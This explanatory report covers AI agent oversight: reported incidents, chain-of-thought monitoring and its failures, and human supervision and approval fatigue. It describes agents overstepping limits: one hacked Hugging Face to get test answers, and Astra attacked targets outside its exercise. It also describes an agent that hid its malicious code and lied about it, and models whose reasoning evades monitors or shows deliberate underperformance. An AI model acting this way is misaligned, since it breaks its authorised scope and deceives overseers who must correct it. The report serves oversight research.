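Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than what Kutasov and colleagues found, but compatible with it. They showed that carefully chosen training can carry over to a very different test, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company, even though Anthropic had applied the new methods to every production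 model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Headlines called the agent "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports two experts' views on that word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, accepted it in a limited sense. He said the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task, though the agent hadn't developed malicious goals of its own.

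The two mostly agree about what happened but differ over whether an assignment includes limits that nobody wrote down. If a salesperson wins a contract by bribing an official, few people would say the salesperson simply did what the employer asked. Hobbhahn's description is better on that point. But "rogue" also suggests rebellion, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents.

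An agent can hide its actions without having a goal of its own. The Record describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a user spotted an agent's malicious code. The agent removed the evidence and claimed the code was there by accident.

The choice of word affects which remedy seems natural. If the agent only did what it was asked, the obvious fixes are for whoever runs it to give clearer instructions and isolate it better. If the model itself is at fault, its developer may need to retrain it or restrict it everywhere. In July, Anthropic said its own incidents were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned too, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

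Governance rules can be based on whether an agent took significant actions that nobody instructed and that breached its limits. A rule aimed at AI systems with hostile goals would miss most of these cases, as would a rule aimed at people who deliberately misuse AI. The AISI made a similar point about its own test, warning that harm can also arise when agents act beyond their authorised scope.

### Why testing before release can't list every strategy

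An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences. Running them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Most would be pointless, so testers look for kinds of behaviour instead, such as deception or unauthorised access, but they still have to think of the situations that trigger it.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that in its security incidents. It had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, but has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real situations and expects that other gaps in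 its testing remain.

Unintended strategies, like ordinary failures, may appear in only some runs of the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

Some behaviour takes too long to appear for a pre-release test to catch it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute still considers pre-release testing necessary, but recommends relying more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether the agent should stay authorised.

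## How far can anyone see why an agent acted?

People can more easily decide whether an agent should stay authorised when they know why it acted. Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a coat, and the shop's agent refuses on the grounds that the return period has ended. The shop allows returns for 30 days after delivery, and the coat arrived 28 days ago, so the refusal is wrong.

Several causes could produce the same refusal. The agent may have counted from the day of the order, 33 days ago, or read an old version of the policy. The customer's rude message may have swayed the decision. Training may also have rewarded the model for keeping refunds low. Depending on the cause, the remedy could range from replacing a document to replacing the model.

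The shop could look for the cause in the model's internal computation, its chain of thought, or its activity log (the record of the agent's inputs, actions and results).

### Inside the model

Whoever runs a language model can record every number it computes, but people can't read an agent's reasons from those numbers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Reading them aloud at one per second would take about 3,700 years and wouldn't explain why an agent made a particular decision, such as refusing a refund.

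Training does not give each parameter its own meaning. When the customer's message arrives, the model combines its parameters with numbers that represent the text, producing temporary numbers called activations. A concept such as "rude" usually corresponds to a pattern across many activations, and each activation is part of many patterns.

Interpretability researchers look for these patterns, for example by training a small program, called a probe, to distinguish the model's activations on polite messages from those on rude ones. If the probe detects rudeness in the coat conversation, the model has represented it, but the rudeness may have had no effect on the refusal. To find out, researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the agent now grants the refund. Researchers used the same approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested. But researchers have to suspect rudeness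 before they can build a probe for it.

Other methods trace how a model reaches a particular answer. The website FirstPrinciples describes a well-known example in which Claude adds 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, Claude may describe adding the ones and carrying the 1, which isn't the method it used. Its internal computation relies on approximate shortcuts. The website calls this "guesswork", which goes too far because a shortcut can be reliable.

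Tracing a model's computation is slow and takes specialists, even for a short sum, and an agent's decision can depend on thousands of words and several tool results. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't see the activations. Developers still rely mainly on text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists monitoring activations among the alternatives the company is investigating, while the monitor it already uses reads the model's inputs, chain of thought, actions and results.

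### Why written reasoning helps

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each fragment of text. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down for a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

In the coat example, the agent might write in the chain that the customer ordered on 30 October, that today is 2 December, and that 33 days is too long. The shop could then tell the agent to count from the delivery date.

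In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a promising but fragile opportunity. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AISI, accepted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and recommended using them alongside other safety methods. They also asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, meaning what a monitor can learn from the chain. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said the method works because models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to leave information out even when told to.

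Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct the July break-in at Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

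A person takes about 12 minutes to read a 3,000-word chain, so another model usually reads it instead, but OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's work with tools has a "significant compute cost". The shop also may not have the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic could return the raw chain to customers, while OpenAI returned only summaries. Google showed the model's thinking in its own console but not through the interface that other software uses. Developers have reasons to withhold chains, since competitors could train models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information.

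### When the chain leaves out the cause

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it describes match the reasoning that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may first settle on an answer, such as refusing a refund, and then write a justification. Writing may help the model compute an answer even though the words don't describe the computation. The exact wording may also carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

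Researchers can't easily compare a model's chain of thought with its internal computation, so they often change the input and check whether the chain mentions the change. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

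These figures cover planted hints in exam questions, where a model can use a hint without writing anything down, so they don't mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. Results vary widely between models. Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, which acknowledged influential hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Results also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

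Using a simple keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5% of chains acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. If the shop's agent behaved similarly, the explanation it sent to the customer would be a much poorer guide to why it acted than its chain.

A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. In the shop example, an agent would contradict itself if it answered yes both when asked whether a return is late and when asked whether it is on time, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

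*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's chain of thought is sometimes unreliable even when the model needs it to solve the task. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a large agent would leave out a dangerous motive. But they do weaken the argument that necessary reasoning must be readable.

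An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. To catch an agent that is about to commit fraud, a monitor needs only some sign of the fraud. The coat refusal is harder because the shop needs to know which of several ordinary influences mattered, and an honest-looking calculation about dates could hide the effect of the rude message.

### Newer models write less down

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. In its tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, tried to infer something about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced it. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's chains were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly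 empty.

The gap narrowed but didn't disappear when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. On one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, that opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the chain looked independent of it.

OpenAI also measured whether models could follow instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as writing it only in lower case. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Astra's result weakens the second of Korbak's two reasons for trusting chains. But a model that can control its chain won't necessarily use that ability to mislead anyone, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

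In the AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the model Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

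Other developers have reported similar difficulties, though Davies and Bearman warn that the companies' tests differ too much to compare directly. The table shows what Davies and Bearman found in disclosures up to mid-October 2026.

| Developer and model | Ease of monitoring the chain | Model's control over the chain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Substantially lower than in earlier models | Substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol |
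| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Concerns similar to OpenAI's about its Mythos-class models | Slightly higher than Mythos Preview with the best prompt |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | "More challenging" than past models, though the chain remains legible and informative | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro for chains of equal length |

Ordinary progress seems to be part of what makes chains of thought harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before further training can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI expects chains to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought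 monitorability*, also links better prediction with unwritten reasoning, and argues that all leading developers should publish how the two are related in their own models.

Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative by rewarding the wrong thing. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may stop mentioning it but keep cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that this pressure can arise by accident when the chain of thought leaks into what a grader sees.

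The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose chains the researchers had made less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from some ordinary models. However, a chain can predict an answer well without describing how the model reached it. For example, a chain that always ended with "so I will refuse" would predict the refusal perfectly even if it left out the rude message.

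### Reasoning that never becomes text

A standard language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers for each fragment of text it writes, so it can reason for longer only by writing more. A looped model runs some layers several times before writing the next fragment, a method also called recurrent depth. This lets it do more reasoning that is recorded only in its activations. Other research designs bypass text altogether. Researchers often call reasoning in activations "neuralese".

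Developers have an incentive to let models reason without words, because writing out every intermediate step uses computing power and limits what the model can pass on from one step to the next. In the shop's case, the chain of thought could shrink to a line saying that the agent refused the refund. The shop would then have to find the cause using the log and interpretability methods that aren't ready to replace the chain of thought.

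In September 2026, The Information reported that part of Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and he and colleagues said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also co-written the 2025 position paper. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

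Davies and Bearman wrote in November that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the report, and that no leading model was confirmed to use a design that lets it reason without text. Pachocki had argued that monitoring would become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's study partly supports this, since it found that both better prediction and some architectural changes increase unwritten reasoning. A ban on looped models would therefore slow the loss of written reasoning as evidence, but probably not stop it.

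### What the log shows

The shop's activity log might contain four entries:

- 14:02:07: The customer's message arrives.
- 14:02:09: The agent looks up the order. The database returns the order date and the delivery date.
- 14:02:10: The agent opens the returns policy, which allows 30 days after delivery.
- 14:02:15: The agent refuses the refund.

The log rules out the old policy as the cause, because it shows that the agent opened the right one. If the database had returned the wrong delivery date, the log would have shown a cause outside the model. But the four entries would look the same whether the agent miscounted the days or reacted to the rude message. Keeping logs takes less effort than studying a model's internals, but logs show what an agent did more clearly than why.

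OpenAI found that a monitor could flag many highly destructive actions without reading the agent's chain of thought, but it had more difficulty with subtle cases. If an agent does poor safety research, for example, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose.

An AISI test of Astra shows that chains of thought can reveal more than a log about why an agent acted, but can still leave its reasons unclear. The AISI gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A log would record those attacks, but the chains also showed that Astra often considered the limits of the exercise before going beyond them, so it hadn't simply overlooked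 them. However, Astra also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the AISI couldn't tell how far that influenced what it did.

A good log also makes experiments possible. The shop could rerun the coat request 200 times with the original message and 200 times with a polite one. Suppose the agent refuses 60% of the time in the first set and 35% in the second. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so rudeness affects the decision, regardless of what is written in the chain of thought. At least 25 of every 60 refusals of the rude message, or about 42%, would not have happened with polite wording.

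The experiment could not show whether rudeness caused this particular customer's refusal. It also requires the same model, the same instructions and a complete copy of the inputs, and someone has to suspect rudeness in the first place. But it needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't rely on the model's own explanation.

### Does governance need explanations?

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems undermine accountability when their reasoning can't be scrutinised. An explanation can show whether a harmful act was a mistake or part of a plan, and whether the fault lies in the model, its instructions or its data. It can also help predict what the agent will do in untested situations. For example, an agent that miscounts dates may get other deadlines wrong, and one that penalises rudeness may be unfair to anyone who complains.

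The opposing view is that employers manage people without knowing exactly why they act. A shop assistant who wrongly refuses a refund may not know why, and may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision. The shop still sets rules, checks samples of work, keeps records and corrects mistakes. It can do the same with an agent, and also repeat the agent's decision hundreds of times, which it cannot do with an employee.

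This reply is convincing in the case of the coat. The customer needs to know which rule and dates the shop applied to point out the error. A person can then check those against the policy and pay the refund without knowing what caused the refusal. A justification that anyone can check is more useful here than a possibly unfaithful account of the agent's reasoning. An unfaithful account could even do harm. If it blamed the dates when the agent had refused because the customer was rude, the shop might rewrite its instruction about dates while rude customers went on losing refunds.

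The comparison with employees is weaker when an action is rare, severe or hard to reverse. An agent's good behaviour may carry over to new situations less predictably than a person's, or may depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested. A company can't repeat a catastrophe in the real world to study it, and a simulation may give a different result. In these cases, developers and regulators need evidence about why an agent acts as it does, as well as a record of good behaviour.

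Chains of thought are currently the most practical source of that evidence, but Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. OpenAI says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Its system card for Astra doesn't specify the limit.

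## Can a person supervise an agent at work?

Supervising an agent means following what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and stepping in when it isn't. As with the coat refund, the supervisor doesn't always need to know why the agent acted.

Suppose a small company has an agent handle its invoices. A fraudster posing as the company's caterer sends an invoice for £1,800 with new bank details. The agent matches the invoice to a real order, enters the new details in the accounts and pays the fraudster. Whether the office manager can prevent the loss depends on how the manager supervises the agent and what the manager sees.

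### Forms of supervision

- Approving every step: the agent waits for permission before each action. The manager would confirm the search for the order, the change to the accounts and the payment.
- Approving only consequential steps: the agent works freely until it reaches an action that someone has marked as important, such as a payment above £100.
- Watching and interrupting: the agent doesn't wait, but the manager follows its activity and can stop it.
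- Reviewing afterwards: the manager checks the finished work, for example by reading a list of the day's payments.

If the manager is at lunch, an agent that needs approval does nothing, but one that the manager is only meant to watch keeps working unsupervised. A review at the end of the day is too late to stop the £1,800 payment to the caterer, but it works well for a draft or code that nobody has used yet.

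Much supervision also happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on mid-2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. The developers listed files the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces that were easy to check. They rarely watched it work. Correcting the agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Reviewing afterwards was laborious because an agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the code, so the developers had to review everything again.

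### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective supervision. The supervisor must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. They think a supervisor who lacks competence is unlikely to meet these conditions, though they don't count competence as a separate one.

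In the caterer's case, a request reading "Pay £1,800 for catering?" gives the manager too little information, because it should also show that the bank details changed today and that the invoice is the only source for them. The manager also needs time to look, and enough experience to know that changed bank details are a common sign of fraud. The company has to accept a refusal even if it delays a genuine payment. The money must also still be in the account when the manager decides.

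Organisations often appoint supervisors without giving them the time, training, authority or incentive to intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Staff could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more notices.

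The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that supervisors have a maximum workload per shift, no other duties while supervising, and authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. It also advises against using a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a group of data protection authorities, warns that human oversight can't make up for a badly designed system.

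### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output because the system has usually been right, without looking for signs that it is wrong this time. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate. Explanations can make the problem worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations that came with simple, easily understood explanations led to poorer choices of antidepressant.

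In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to study the problem. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

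Participants went beyond the compulsory checks of the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 and produced evidence of the fault in only 35. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the fault, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is sound.

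Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. The EDPS checklist recommends planting occasional errors to keep supervisors alert, and rotating staff between tasks. Feedback may help too. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults before seeing their results for the first three tasks and 51% afterwards, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

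### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many actions stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before every command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

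A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for permission, blocked 89% of the same commands.

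Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own work. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Many may not have read the requests closely, or not have understood them. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

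Frequent requests for approval also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues similarly found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Requiring approval at every step can therefore lead to less supervision than requiring it more selectively.

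### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on real use. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

| Claude Code users | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
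| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Newer users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

The interruption rate also doesn't show how many harmful actions users miss. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the Microsoft interviews, developers noticed trouble mainly through rough cues such as an unusually long run.

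Most turns left little time to intervene, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Nobody has to be watching for this to work, but the model has to detect its own uncertainty. Claude would have paid the fraudster without asking if nothing about the invoice had seemed doubtful.

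Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of actions overall, with 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

OpenAI has published a smaller, illustrative snapshot of its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. An automated reviewer refused seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The snapshot suggests roughly how often manual approval would interrupt users, but it doesn't show how people's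 supervision changes with experience.

### When stopping comes too late

A stop button can prevent only an agent's later actions. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a manager notices a mistake after three minutes, the agent has already taken ten more actions.

Once the £1,800 has left the account, the company can ask its bank to recover the money, but the fraudster may have moved it. If the agent emails a customer the wrong price, the manager can send a correction, but the customer will still have seen the first email. Confidential information is even harder to take back. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, deleting the page wouldn't have removed any copies that people had already made.

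A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. This works well for a document with a version history, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it needs a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Restoring the company's accounts to that morning's version would erase the record of the payment without bringing the money back, and would also delete whatever colleagues had entered since. The weakness of automatic kill switches is that someone has to anticipate which events should trigger them.

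Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself do damage. If the agent has cancelled one caterer but not yet booked another, halting it leaves the company with no lunch. A good stopping procedure therefore includes reporting any unfinished work to the supervisor.

If an orchestrating agent has given three sub-agents a batch of invoices each, stopping the orchestrator may leave all three running. The harness needs to track every sub-agent, stop them together and cut off their access to the payment system. Sub-agents can also make an unauthorised task look legitimate. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so a check that covers only the sub-agent's work may treat the task as the user's request. Auto mode therefore checks tasks when the orchestrator hands them over.

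Companies can make some actions easier to undo by adding a delay. The agent could place payments in a queue for two hours, hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes, and move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for a month. The manager then has a chance to intervene, if someone checks the queue.

### Sorting an office agent's actions

Anthropic has graded the harm from agents' actions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The invoice company could sort its agent's actions more simply, by whether someone can undo each one and how much a mistake would cost.

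| Action | Can someone undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and orders | Nothing to undo | Very low | No approval |
| Draft an email | Yes | Very low | No approval |
| Correct an entry in the accounts | Yes, if someone notices | Usually low | No approval; check a weekly sample |
| Confirm receipt of an invoice by email | No | Low | No approval; fixed wording |
| Pay a known supplier under £100 | Often not | Low | No approval, up to £500 a day in total |
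| Pay £100 or more | Often not | High | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | High | Approval, after phoning the supplier |
| Send staff pay records outside the company | No | Very high | Blocked |

A rough calculation helps with borderline cases. Approval is worth having when:

chance of a mistake × chance the manager notices it × loss nobody can recover > cost of the manager's time

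Suppose 1% of large payments are wrong and the manager catches half of those. Checking a payment of £1,800 then saves an average of £9. If the manager's time costs £30 an hour, a three-minute check costs £1.50. Even if the manager caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the check would save an average of £2.45. Now suppose a wrong entry in the accounts costs £5 to correct. With the same error and catch rates, checking an entry saves an average of 2.5p, but ten seconds of the manager's time costs about 8p.

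The calculation leaves out one cost of unnecessary approvals, which is that they make the manager less likely to notice the mistakes that matter.

An action that is easy to reverse can also be riskier than it looks. Anyone can change the caterer's bank details back in a few seconds, but if nobody does, the next payment goes to the fraudster. The company should therefore judge an action partly by what it makes possible later. The daily limit on small payments exists for a similar reason, since twenty payments of £90 add up to £1,800.

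The harness should enforce these rules, because an agent trying to finish a task may misjudge which of its actions need permission. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for using a separate reviewer. The main agent's job is to complete the task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

### Does close supervision defeat the purpose?

People use agents to save time, and supervising them uses up some of the time saved. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be costly and can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work on its own. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Such sessions are becoming more common. The Next Web reports OpenAI data showing that requests for tasks estimated to take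 at least eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

This is a strong objection to approving every step, but a weaker one to approving a few. If the invoice agent takes 400 actions a day and six need approval, the manager spends 18 minutes on them at three minutes each. Approving all 400 would take 67 minutes even at ten seconds each, and ten seconds is too little time to judge a suspicious payment. OpenAI similarly lets Codex take everyday low-risk actions and stops riskier ones for review, though an automated reviewer now handles many of those reviews.

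People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the gap may exist because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that people don't approve everything automatically.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the experiments on approval and hidden faults support its conclusion. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

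Selective approval has limits too. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from a sample in which almost half the actions were software engineering, where people can test work and undo changes before release. An agent that mostly pays bills or writes to customers would need approval more often. Someone supervising fifty invoice agents would also face 300 approvals a day.

Supervision depends partly on recognising the costly actions in advance. If an agent misreads an order in the morning and asks to pay the wrong amount in the afternoon, the request may look normal. A manager can catch the mistake only if the request includes the original order or someone checks the earlier work.

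## What new failures appear when agents interact?

Two AI agents can each do their job properly and still fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with simulated drivers that had to let an emergency vehicle through. They trained one language model on American conventions, where drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the specialised training.

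Each specialised model could have passed a test alongside drivers from its own country. Testing them separately can't reveal the problem, because neither has a fault until it meets the other. Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents share a goal but fail to work together, like the two drivers.
- Conflict: agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off.
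- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

### Misunderstandings between agents

Miscoordination is most likely when one organisation splits a task between several agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary sentences that don't mention the departure city or the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most travellers are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form with compulsory fields, the booking agent would have found the departure airport blank and asked for it.

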